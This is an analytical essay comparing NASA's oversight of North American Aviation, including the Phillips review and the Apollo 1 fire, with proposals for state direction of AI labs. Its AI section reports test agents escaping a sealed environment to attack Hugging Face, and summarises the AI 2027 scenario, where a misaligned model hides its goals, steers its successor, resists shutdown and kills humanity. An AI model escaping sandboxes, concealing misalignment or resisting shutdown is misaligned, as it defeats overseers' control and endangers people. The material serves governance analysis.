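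Von Braun believed the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without all-up testing. In the later part of Mueller's schedule, Saturn Vs launched two months apart. At that rate, four more uncrewed flights before Apollo 8 would have delayed the landing from July 1969 to March 1970. The real delay might have been shorter, because under the stepwise plan NASA could have flown first stages before the upper stages were ready.

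### One delivery date for every contractor

Holmes's plan would have let Boeing's first stage fly with dummy upper stages while North American and Douglas finished the real ones. Mueller's all-up testing removed that option. The first launch had to wait for Boeing, North American, Douglas, IBM and the spacecraft, so whichever was latest set the date. If five pieces each have an independent 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent.

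Mueller therefore set a latest delivery date for every rocket and spacecraft. The first Saturn V had to reach Florida by June 1966 and its spacecraft by May, for a launch the following January. Another rocket and spacecraft were due every two to four months after that. He set the contractors' dates early enough that flights could happen several months before his proposed launch dates, which left some room for delay. Because he demanded complete systems, companies were also not supposed to meet their dates by shipping unfinished hardware and completing it at the launch site.

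Webb thought the policy imposed stronger discipline on both the contractors and NASA. It also made one company's delay much more serious, since finished hardware from the others would sit idle. For the Saturn V, the slowest piece was North American's second stage.

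## North American Aviation, the Phillips review and the Apollo 1 fire

By late 1965 North American had spent four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars on the second stage, which NASA called the S-II, but had not yet fired a stage with its flight systems working. In September a structural test version broke apart under load at Seal Beach, California. The same division was also late with the command and service modules. In October Mueller wrote to the company's president, J. Leland Atwood, to say how serious he thought the situation was. He also telephoned to suggest that a NASA team examine the company, and Atwood agreed.

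### The review of November and December 1965

Phillips took nearly 100 NASA experts to North American, according to Landis. From November 22 to December 6, they examined planning and cost control, contracts and purchasing, engineering, manufacturing, quality, and the head office's supervision of the space division. On December 19, Phillips sent Atwood the team's notes, with a letter saying that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance."

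The findings, which Phillips set out in the *Phillips Report* (1965), were bad for both programs.

| | Second stage | Command and service modules |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The company had rescheduled the first firing with all systems five times, for a total delay of more than a year | The first spacecraft for a crew was more than a year late, even though NASA had dropped seven vehicles from the order |
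| Cost | The estimate for ten stages had more than tripled | The company expected the reduced program to cost more than the larger one |
| Technical problems | Welding, insulation that would not bond, parts that failed their tests | Welding and bonding, failed tanks, engine life, weight, electrical power |

Phillips's team traced these problems to the way the division was organized. Each program manager directly controlled less than half of the labor on his program. Departments set their own tasks, schedules and budgets, and when they fell behind, they changed the plan to match. Engineers were not following the configuration management procedures the company had agreed with NASA. Apollo Explorer notes that the company had planned a higher-level change control board for that August, so it had known about this problem for some time.

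NASA's inspectors were finding many defects that the company's own inspectors had passed, and hardware was leaving the factory unfinished. The S-II-T, a complete test stage for ground firings, arrived in Mississippi with about 21,000 hours of work still to do, and by December that had grown to more than 50,000 hours.

The team wanted the program managers to have real authority over the people working for them. It asked the company to divide the work into defined packages, tighten its inspections and finish hardware before shipping it. The team thought the division could do the job better with fewer people. Atwood had until the end of January to report what he was doing, and the team would return in March. The team recommended going ahead with an incentive contract for the command module, but not for the second stage until that program was under control. An incentive contract needs a believable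 cost target, and the company's October estimate for the stage was so far above its September estimate that Mueller called it "shocking".

NASA did not tell North American whom to appoint. Phillips wrote that solving the company's internal problems was its own prerogative and responsibility, within the requirements of the contracts. Mueller went further in his own letter, urging Atwood to move ineffective people out of the division's upper ranks. He also regretted not having pressed harder, fifteen months earlier, for drastic steps such as transferring the S-II stage to the company's Los Angeles division, which would still have kept it within North American.

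The reviewers were not neutral. The *Bibliographical Note* to a NASA history lists Shea, Rees and O'Connor among those who wrote the team's report, and these men helped run the Houston and Marshall offices that supervised the company. They knew the work well but had little reason to emphasize NASA's share of the problems. Atwood later said that his company could not fully control its design work until NASA's mission requirements had stabilized. Storms, who ran the space division, had made a similar complaint in 1963.

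### What the company did

Atwood described his response in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967), the record of a hearing after the fire. He formed groups from across the company to carry out nearly all the recommendations. He sent the division a new chief inspector, a new manufacturing director and the company's chief engineer, but he kept Storms. One of NASA's team leaders came back to help him improve program control.

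The review team returned in April 1966, and Phillips later testified that at the time he had "reasonably good confidence" in the changes. Time's *Blind Spot* reports that the company ran $250 million over budget in one year until NASA forced it to cut 3,000 employees. But as far as Atwood could recall, the team gave its April approval only orally, and the company found no record of meeting the team again.

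On May 28, 1966, about a month after that visit, the S-II-T burst during a pressure test in Mississippi. Better management had evidently not yet made the hardware or its testing dependable. NASA began another audit of the company and had nearly finished it in January 1967.

### The fire of January 27, 1967

That evening Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside Command Module 012, on the pad at Kennedy. NASA called this a "plugs-out" test because it simulated a launch with the vehicle as close to flight condition as was practical on the ground. The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the outside air pressure.

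At 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire. The cabin ruptured about fifteen seconds later, and within about twenty-five seconds the fire had used up the oxygen. All three men died from breathing toxic gases. The hatch opened inward, so the pressure inside held it shut, and removing it took at least ninety seconds even in normal conditions. Workers outside needed nearly five minutes to get it off.

Webb appointed a review board under Floyd Thompson, the director of NASA's Langley center. Six of the board's eight members worked for NASA. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* did not conclusively identify an ignition source. The most probable one was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side, where wiring passed close to the cabin's air-control equipment. Investigators closely reproduced the fire in a full-scale mock-up.

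The oxygen made a small arc much more dangerous. Air at sea level contains oxygen at a pressure of about 3 pounds per square inch. In flight the cabin would hold pure oxygen at 5 pounds, about 1.6 times the oxygen pressure in sea-level air, but during the test it held oxygen at more than five times the sea-level pressure. Ordinary cabin materials can burn very fast in that atmosphere.

### A hazard that everyone had accepted

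According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), NASA had reasoned that a fire needs oxygen, fuel and an ignition source, and believed it had eliminated every ignition source. This belief affected other decisions about the spacecraft, whose cabin had no fire extinguishing system or quick-opening hatch.

NASA had considered a hatch like those on Mercury and Gemini, but decided that the danger of it opening by accident in space outweighed the benefit. North American had proposed a hatch with explosive charges so that the crew could escape by parachute before landing. NASA turned it down, and Dale Myers, who managed the spacecraft program for the company, told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that the company had agreed with the decision.

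The oxygen atmosphere and the slow hatch were therefore part of the approved design. A change board could approve a safer design only after someone had recognized a hazard and proposed a change. An inspector could confirm that the hatch matched its drawing without asking whether a crew could get out through it. The formal reviews were a better chance to question the design, but the NASA and company engineers at them shared the same assumption.

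North American had to identify which of the 104 tests planned for the spacecraft were hazardous. It classified 54 as hazardous using NASA's criteria, which did not include a cabin full of oxygen. The plugs-out test, during which the fire broke out, was not among the 54, so no fire or medical team stood by at the pad.

The danger was known, as NASA had published a study of fire and blast hazards in space cabins in 1964. But Mercury and Gemini had both used pure oxygen, and hundreds of hours of testing without a serious fire had made people complacent. At least in this case, NASA's in-house competence failed because the test planners used criteria that didn't reflect what the agency knew.

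The review board also found that people had ignored existing procedures. When North American delivered the command module, it had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders. Engineers issued 623 more after delivery, and 22 of these were missing from the configuration records at the time of the fire. The company's specifications for flammable materials differed from Houston's. The test procedure was revised the evening before the test, and crews had too little time to study the 209 pages of changes. NASA and company officials agreed orally to proceed without signing the list of problems they had to clear first.

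Workers taking the spacecraft apart found a wrench socket left inside. North American had a system for logging tools in and out, but no one could tell from the logs who had left the socket or when.

These lapses are more like the problems that Phillips had found in 1965. His team had complained about poor workmanship, unfinished deliveries and unreliable configuration records, and the command module that burned was on the production line when the team visited. NASA officials testified that the review's findings had no connection with the accident. They were right that its main text did not mention fire or the oxygen atmosphere, but they claimed too much, since nobody knew exactly what had started the fire and poor wiring could have caused it.

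Perfect compliance would have made an electrical arc less likely, but an arc would still have been dangerous. The spacecraft contained about 20 miles of wire, and Myers conceded that an arc might occur in some spacecraft whatever the company did.

### Dividing the blame

The board found deficiencies in the command module's design, workmanship and quality control, and faulted all the organizations responsible for planning the test. It also blamed poor relations among NASA's centers and between the centers and the contractor. It did not apportion blame or name individuals. NASA was largely investigating itself, but the Senate committee took the board's criticisms of the agency as evidence that the board had been objective.

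In public, Seamans, by then NASA's deputy administrator, emphasized North American's part in the fire. He said the company had not always shown "sufficient dedication either to engineering design or workmanship." Atwood answered that NASA had reviewed and approved the drawings, so both had accepted the design. He also pointed out that a NASA official had conducted the test.

Atwood's argument is stronger for the atmosphere and the hatch than for the wiring. NASA had set the requirements and decided on the hatch, whereas the company controlled how its technicians made and installed the wires. But NASA accepted the spacecraft knowing that work on it was unfinished. An inspection system that finds many defects is of limited use if the agency takes delivery anyway to protect the schedule.

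### Mondale's copy of the review

NASA had not told Congress about the 1965 review. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it at a hearing on February 27, 1967, one NASA official replied, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." In April, Atwood told a House subcommittee that Phillips had not given the company a copy of any report.

Mondale obtained a leaked copy of the Phillips review and used it to criticize NASA in the hearings. NASA and North American officials then said it was only a set of notes. Mondale pointed out that its title was "NASA Review Team Report" and that the text used the word "report" at least ten times. By May, NASA's witnesses were calling the review "an extraordinary effort".

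Webb was fairly open about the accident itself. On February 3, a week after the fire, he released the board's first progress report to Congress and the press, according to Apollo Explorer. He was more protective of NASA's dealings with its contractor. Time's *Back to the Job* reports that he argued the company had corrected its problems and that publicity would only hamper NASA's relationship with it. Representative John Wydler of New York told him, "I think you have an obsession with secrecy, Mr. Webb."

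Webb's argument has some merit. A company that expects to read its customer's criticisms in the newspaper will be less frank about its problems, and the Senate committee agreed that not every detail had to be public. But NASA could have briefed the committee privately. The committee said it should have known about the situation, and according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, NASA's authorizing legislation required the agency to keep Congress fully informed.

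Webb apparently did not know the report existed until after the fire. If so, the 1963 reorganization had brought news of the contractor's problems from the plant to Mueller and Phillips in Washington, but this most serious criticism did not reach Webb, the one official above them who had to answer to Congress for it.

Mondale complained that NASA had a habit of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information". Two other members of the committee, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, suggested that NASA promptly report any contract of more than about $20 million on which it expected a 15 percent overrun, repeated failures to meet major deadlines, and any contractor whose problems required an exceptional review. The S-II program, whose estimated cost had more than tripled, would have met the first of these conditions long before Phillips went to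 California.

Webb spent much of his time after the fire trying to regain Congress's confidence, according to *Leadership and Changing Times*, a chapter by NASA's head of space science at the time. Apollo kept its funding, partly because the whole world was watching, but Webb began to sense less support for anything that might follow.

### Changes after the fire

In 1967 Atwood replaced the president of the space division with William Bergen, formerly of the Martin Company, a change he had not made after the Phillips review of 1965. He also hired Bastian Hello, who had managed Martin's work on the Gemini rocket, to run North American's operation at Cape Kennedy. Atwood denied that these changes reflected the review. NASA had urged him to examine the division's leadership more than a year before the fire, but he decided for himself when to replace its head.

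Webb and Atwood discussed contract terms with stronger incentives and penalties. NASA also reduced North American's share of Apollo. The company would build sixteen standard command modules, and Webb planned to hire another firm to modify them for particular missions. To keep the company's attention on Apollo, NASA withheld follow-on work using Apollo hardware, and it froze the design for the rest of Block II production.

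Webb hired Boeing to help fit the spacecraft and rockets together, under a technical integration and evaluation contract with a statement of work dated June 15, 1967. NASA had taken this task away from General Electric in 1963, when Boeing objected to being supervised by a competitor. Now Boeing would examine how its own hardware fitted with North American's. This created the same conflict of interest, and a House subcommittee investigated it in 1968. North American was probably in a weaker position to object after the fire.

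In May 1967 the astronaut Frank Borman led a NASA team to Downey to help redefine the Block II spacecraft, according to Apollo Explorer. The most important change was that engineers, while still trying to prevent electrical arcs, now assumed that one might happen and made sure there was little for it to ignite.

| | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin materials | Weak limits on what could burn, and none on where it went | Strict control of the amount and location of anything that could burn |
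| Hatch | Opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove | Opens outward in less than 5 seconds |
| Wiring | Teflon wrap in some exposed places | Metal covers |
| Atmosphere on the pad | Pure oxygen | Systems able to use air, if fire tests showed a need |
| Tests in pure oxygen | Not classified as hazardous | All classified as hazardous |

NASA also set up a flight safety office independent of the program office, and Congress ordered the agency to appoint an outside safety panel. Both could question an accepted design without waiting for the people who had approved it to propose a change.

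Stricter inspection made the company's work look worse at first. Inspectors at Kennedy initially recorded 74 discrepancies on Spacecraft 017, the next due to fly. After the fire, NASA and North American wrote more precise rules, such as requiring a tie every 4 inches, give or take half an inch, on some wire bundles. By spring the count had reached about 1,300. Myers said that many of these had no bearing on whether the spacecraft could fly. He had an interest in saying so, but a defect count does depend heavily on how closely inspectors look.

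### Why NASA kept the company

North American was NASA's largest contractor in both 1965 and 1966. Brooke asked Atwood whether he found this astounding, given the trouble in 1965, and Atwood said he did not. Brooke and Percy thought NASA had never made clear that it would look for another supplier if the work was poor. They suspected the company felt safe once it had the original contract.

North American had good reason to feel safe, because NASA had no other company ready to build the command module. If replacing North American after the fire had caused the same delay NASA had expected from replacing the Delta rocket's supplier, the delay would have lasted until between July 1968 and July 1969, and the command module was far more complicated than the Delta. A new company would also have lacked the experience of the engineers who designed the module. Dropping North American entirely would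 have stopped work on the Saturn V's second stage and engines as well.

Unlike Schriever, who had paid for some backup suppliers, NASA had not paid a second company to develop a command module, which would have been very expensive. NASA could have threatened to replace North American more credibly in 1962, before the company had built up years of knowledge that nobody else had.

NASA and North American depended on each other. Mueller estimated that the spacecraft and the second stage made up 98 percent of the space division's business, so NASA could have ruined the division by leaving, but only by ruining Apollo's schedule too. In practice it relied on lesser measures, such as sending in its own people, embarrassing the company's president, withholding better contract terms and giving future work to others. This pressure worked slowly, and it got fuller results after the Apollo 1 fire killed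 three astronauts than it had before.

### Did NASA's oversight fail?

There is a strong case that NASA's oversight of North American failed. NASA had people at the company's plant throughout, yet the Senate committee could not see why the responsible centers had let problems get so bad before acting. When NASA did act, it concentrated on schedules, costs and workmanship, and missed a hazard that it had helped to create. Landis is too generous in writing that Congress found no fault with Phillips's management system, because the Senate committee's report listed change orders and configuration control among the deficiencies.

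The opposite reading is that NASA's oversight allowed the agency to recover quickly from the fire. Its engineers had the knowledge, access and authority to redesign the spacecraft with North American's engineers. Apollo 7 carried a crew in October 1968, about twenty months after Apollo 1 had been due to launch. Apollo's estimated cost immediately rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent.

NASA was lucky in some respects, however. The Block II spacecraft was already in development when the fire happened, and its design included many of the changes the review board recommended. The S-II had also delayed the first Saturn V, as Mueller had predicted in 1965, and the lunar module was still not ready for a crew in the summer of 1968, so some of the time NASA spent on the command module barely delayed the program.

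Both readings are partly right. NASA was good at finding out whether a company had met its requirements, and its technical staff helped it fix problems much faster once everyone recognized them. It was much worse at noticing when the requirements were dangerous, because the people checking the work had approved those requirements.

NASA also had trouble maintaining its discipline. In 1986, after the space shuttle Challenger and its crew were lost, NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, asked Phillips to lead a study of how the agency organized and managed its work. Landis reports that Phillips found the program discipline he had brought to Apollo had eroded in both the shuttle and space station programs. Fletcher adopted many of Phillips's recommendations, and Phillips saw improvement when he returned in 1988.

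## Proposals and scenarios in which the state directs private AI labs

Private companies began the frontier labs' work with their investors' money and without a government order, whereas NASA ordered the spacecraft that North American built. According to Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, this is also the crucial difference between AI and the atomic bomb, because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. A state that wanted to direct the labs would have to take charge of work already under way.

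Since 2024, several writers have predicted or proposed ways the state might direct private AI labs. They differ over who would own the labs, who would give the orders, what legal instrument would back those orders, and who would check that the AI was safe. Few discuss the daily supervision of contractors that took up much of NASA's effort.

### A merger and a long contract

The best-known prediction is in "The Project", chapter IV of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, who had worked at a frontier lab, expects the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

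Aschenbrenner takes most of his parallels from the Manhattan Project, but the arrangement he expects is closer to defense contracting. He writes that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that a contract might set up a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud computing companies and the government. This would leave much more in private hands than the nuclear weapons program does, where private companies help make parts of weapons but may never possess a finished one.

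Aschenbrenner worries most about espionage. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, so anyone who steals the file has the model. He thinks a private company probably could not protect its weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He also thinks it would be reckless to let a chief executive command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world, whereas courts, laws and military traditions restrain elected governments. He writes that the labs' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested." He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and soon had to take him back.

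The danger of theft is a good reason for the government to get involved, but it does not require a merger. Officials could guard the labs' buildings, vet their staff and help defend their networks without deciding what the labs build. The argument about chief executives supports public authority over AI, but it does not show whether the officials in charge could judge the work.

Aschenbrenner describes the kind of decision that managers of a government AGI project would face. Some safety measurements look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months might clarify them, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. NASA's managers also had to weigh evidence against the schedule after Apollo 6, but they had engineers who could trace a failure to a broken fuel line. Aschenbrenner admits that he is not confident a government project would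 be competent. He recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard blamed slow officials for delaying the atomic bomb by at least a year, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize an AGI project.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*. Under the proposal, however, the government would act as a customer. According to MeriTalk, the commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Agencies normally depend on annual appropriations, so a multiyear contract gives a company more confidence that the government will still be buying when an expensive data center opens.

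eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* reports that the commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI projects a "DX" rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A supplier that cannot meet all its delivery dates must put DX orders ahead of the others. The rating affects only a program's priority with suppliers, although MeriTalk describes it as a source of top funding. President Kennedy gave Apollo the same rating in April 1962.

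The commission invoked the Manhattan Project but proposed to buy from private companies. A priority rating and a long contract help the government get more of a product sooner, but they would not by themselves let officials inspect or stop a lab's work, or approve its designs. NASA got those powers from the detailed terms of its contracts, and an AGI program would need to write such terms into its own.

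### The case for Apollo as the model

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell answered the commission by arguing that Apollo was the better model. They prefer Apollo because it was public and civilian and involved the whole of society, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one product. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

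Their main argument is that a secret, militarized AGI program would make people distrust AI, as they came to distrust nuclear power. They say nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost the public's trust because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. They think a similar loss of trust in AI would be harmful because they regard AGI as a general-purpose technology. Following Jeffrey Ding, they argue that a country benefits from such a technology mainly by using it throughout its economy, rather than just by inventing it.

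Chessen and Martell also doubt that the United States would win a race based on construction. China planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity about five times as fast as the United States.

They would therefore fund much more than AGI development. Their program includes AI education, offices to help small businesses adopt AI (as agricultural extension offices help farmers), safety research, and research into approaches that the companies neglect. It would also collect data on how experts solve problems, build power plants, and conduct diplomacy with China.

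Much of this resembles the education and outreach that surrounded Apollo, such as the scholarship program through which Martell's mother got a mathematics degree in 1962. Chessen and Martell do not discuss how NASA controlled the companies that built the spacecraft. They want the government to work with the private sector on testing for national security threats, but do not say who could reject a company's model or order changes to it. The government could carry out most of their program and still leave the labs to decide what to build.

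These proposals somewhat idealize Apollo. NASA kept the Phillips review from Congress, and Air Force officers, including Phillips, held many of the program's management posts. Because Apollo was part of a race with the Soviet Union, calling an AGI program a new Apollo would probably do little to reassure China.

Chessen and Martell say that each program used about 0.4 percent of the economy's output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, but that was the share only in each program's most expensive year. They thought the cost of training a single model might reach $100 billion by 2027. If so, a program with Apollo's peak budget could pay to train one model a year, with nothing left for schools or power plants.

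Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, finds the nuclear comparison useful in some respects. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), she compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a chief executive's authority to release an AI model. In both cases one person can make a decision that might harm millions. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the heads of AI companies answer to investors and shareholders. Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's concern about chief executives, but she wants oversight and regulation that apply to every developer.

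She finds a larger difference in what the Pentagon calls "surety", keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. The military guards its warheads, while AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for their task.

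Gibbons concludes that surety is much harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons. The incident also counts against the idea that a government chain of command would make AI safe, because the agents got out through a weakness in the test environment, which would have been just as weak under military command.

### Soft nationalization and the private alternative

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expect soft nationalization, in which the state gains control of the labs without buying them. They think the government will begin with mild measures, add stronger ones when events seem to demand them, and stop when it has enough control to address its national security concerns. They offer this as a prediction and do not recommend it.

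Cheng and Katzke list thirteen kinds of measure the government might take. It might monitor a lab's daily operations or take them over. It might limit what the lab develops, how much computing power it uses and who can buy its models. It could also restrict what researchers publish and where they work, set security standards, buy shares in the lab or impose a special tax on its profits.

In the mildest example, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top AI researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In a more serious one, set in 2029, Chinese drone swarms alarm Washington, and the government ties the labs more closely to its weapons programs. Only in the most extreme example, set in 2035, does the government take full ownership of a company, a biotech startup whose AI can design unusually lethal viruses.

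They think full nationalization is unlikely partly because the companies are so large. Several labs belong to corporations worth more than $1 trillion each, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion when they wrote. Taking only the labs would be cheaper, but the parent companies have built their long-term plans around them and would fight it in court and in Congress.

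These obstacles would matter less to a government convinced that AGI could decide a war. Cheng and Katzke are more persuasive when they argue that the state can control a company without owning it. Officials who can already decide what a model may do and who may use it would gain little from owning the lab. Even a frightened government would probably try controls short of ownership first, because it could impose them sooner.

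The theory is difficult to test, since almost anything the government does to a lab fits somewhere on the list. Its riskiest claim is that full ownership would be a last resort, because the government is already taking partial ownership of companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration had acquired shares or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies within a year. Senior officials had also reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. The administration had used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, which suggests that even a small stake can give the state considerable control over a particular decision.

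In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model that would give the state less room to take control. One or more private companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world would buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate the work. Bostrom thought the situation in June 2025 was already fairly close to this.

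Bostrom points out that the US government owns no part of most defense contractors but controls them more than it controls most companies. It is their main customer, issues security clearances and limits what foreigners may learn. It can also demand priority for its orders and block foreign investors. It stations its own employees in the contractors' plants, much as NASA did with its resident managers at Douglas and North American.

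He thinks investors could reasonably see such powers as a way of taking their company without buying it. Defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important congressional districts. AI companies may find it harder to protect themselves in these ways because they will probably employ few people for their size and may get the blame for lost jobs.

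Bostrom proposes that the US government promise not to nationalize a lab, impose special punitive taxes on it or force its foreign shareholders to sell. The company could also put some of its data centers abroad, where it would be harder for the government to seize them. He also suggests giving several countries a cryptographic key each, and having the American data centers run only as long as enough of those countries keep sending signed messages.

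Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own equal shares and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide.

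That difference is small, and the estimate for stocks is rough. Control of the company could also be much more concentrated than its profits. In one version of Bostrom's model, an ordinary share carries one vote, while shares for the founders and other key parties carry 1,000 votes each.

The protections for investors could also make AI harder to control. In Bostrom's model, the government can stop a company from developing more advanced AI systems until it meets safety standards. But he wants politicians and other powerful people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. A long safety pause would hurt these shareholders too, giving them a similar reason to oppose it.

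Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and compares using it then to managing a military campaign by issuing regulatory codes. For that situation, he suggests a government task force that meets regularly with the company, officials inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. He leaves open what any of these groups could forbid.

### Who could stop a training run

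*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, depicts the failure of an oversight board. They offered it as a forecast, not a recommendation. In the scenario, a private company called OpenBrain leads the American race and works closely with the government. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they do not predict full nationalization. They expect the labs to end up in the "same bucket as uranium miners", as private businesses of strategic importance.

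In the story, OpenBrain's most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. The company's researchers find signs of this but cannot prove it. A joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Quick retraining removes the warning signs, and the officials don't realize that it has only hidden the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon.

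In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The government combines the leading American projects, centralizes their computing power and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a design that keeps the model's reasoning readable, to catch misalignment as it emerges. The resulting superintelligence obeys senior company and government officials, which gives a small group power over humanity's future.

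The scenario is a story, so it cannot show that outside researchers would be enough. AI Futures Project, which created it, later questioned whether OpenBrain could shut the model down so easily. Its variant *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins from the state of the industry in early 2026 and supposes that Agent-4 resists. The original race ending still describes a plausible way for oversight to fail, in which the committee has the authority to stop the work but cannot tell whether the company has solved the problem.

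*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who could stop such a project and how. The paper assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development but does not argue that it should. It bases its recommendations partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. They would also report each time "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in efficiency, grew by a set amount. At the time, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google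 DeepMind twice.

Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's board. Hastings-Woodhouse models this on CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, which limits the harm a saboteur could do. If the senior people could not resolve the matter, the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to a Toyota factory, where anyone on the production line can stop it.

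The board would also have to approve each major step:

- starting to train a model
- moving from the initial training to the later stages
- using the model inside the project
- giving it access to more systems, data or computing power

At each step, the technical team would present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. The work could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed, so a few dissenters could block it. NASA's design certification review was stricter because it required every signature. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding.

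She also proposes a formal process for government and contractor employees to dispute technical decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a process, in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint. In the AGI project, employees could stay anonymous by having someone else present their complaint. A separate team would estimate risks without being responsible for managing them. Such a team might have questioned the requirements that NASA's own reviewers accepted before the Apollo 1 fire.

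Nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would therefore probably lead to pauses. She thinks a single project could keep to its rules more easily than competing companies can, and she notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer overtook it. But the government would probably have started the project to stay ahead of China, and a supermajority of the board might give way to that pressure as a company would.

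| Proposal or scenario | Owner of the labs | Who gives the orders | Instrument | Who checks safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Private owners, perhaps in a joint venture with the state | A government chain of command | Defense contract or something similar | The same chain of command |
| Slowdown ending | Private owners | OpenBrain and government officials | A merger of projects and computing power | Outside researchers and the joint committee |
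| US-China commission | Private owners | Left to the contracts | Multiyear contracts and a DX rating | Left to the contracts |
| Chessen and Martell's Apollo | Private owners | Left open | Federal funding and coordination | Government and companies together |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's central project | Private or public | Project leaders and a binding board | Direct government control, with a law to empower the board | The board, auditors and a risk team |
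| Soft nationalization | Mostly private owners | Company managers, with growing state control | Any of thirteen kinds of measure | Depends on the measures |
| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders around the world | Company managers | Regulation, perhaps a partnership | The host government |

### Less state control or full public ownership

Thierer rejects nearly everything in the table that goes beyond general regulation. He opposes both outright nationalization and "soft" nationalization, a term he uses more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke do, to mean government shares or profit-sharing deals. He thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches survive, and that companies would then compete to please officials in the hope of protection or procurement contracts.

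Thierer's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix it, and Kahn concluded that the airlines had so much influence over the board that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. Thierer also worries about free speech, because a government that can keep a steel plant open through its stake in the owner might use a stake in an AI company to influence the output of the company's models. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

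Webb's protectiveness toward North American after the fire somewhat supports the worry that contractors and officials grow too close. But Thierer's description of thousands of entrepreneurs competing freely does not fit frontier AI very well, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. Aschenbrenner expected only two or three leading developers. The state can also direct companies by contract without ending competition, as Schriever's use of backup suppliers showed. Broad taxes would not help stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

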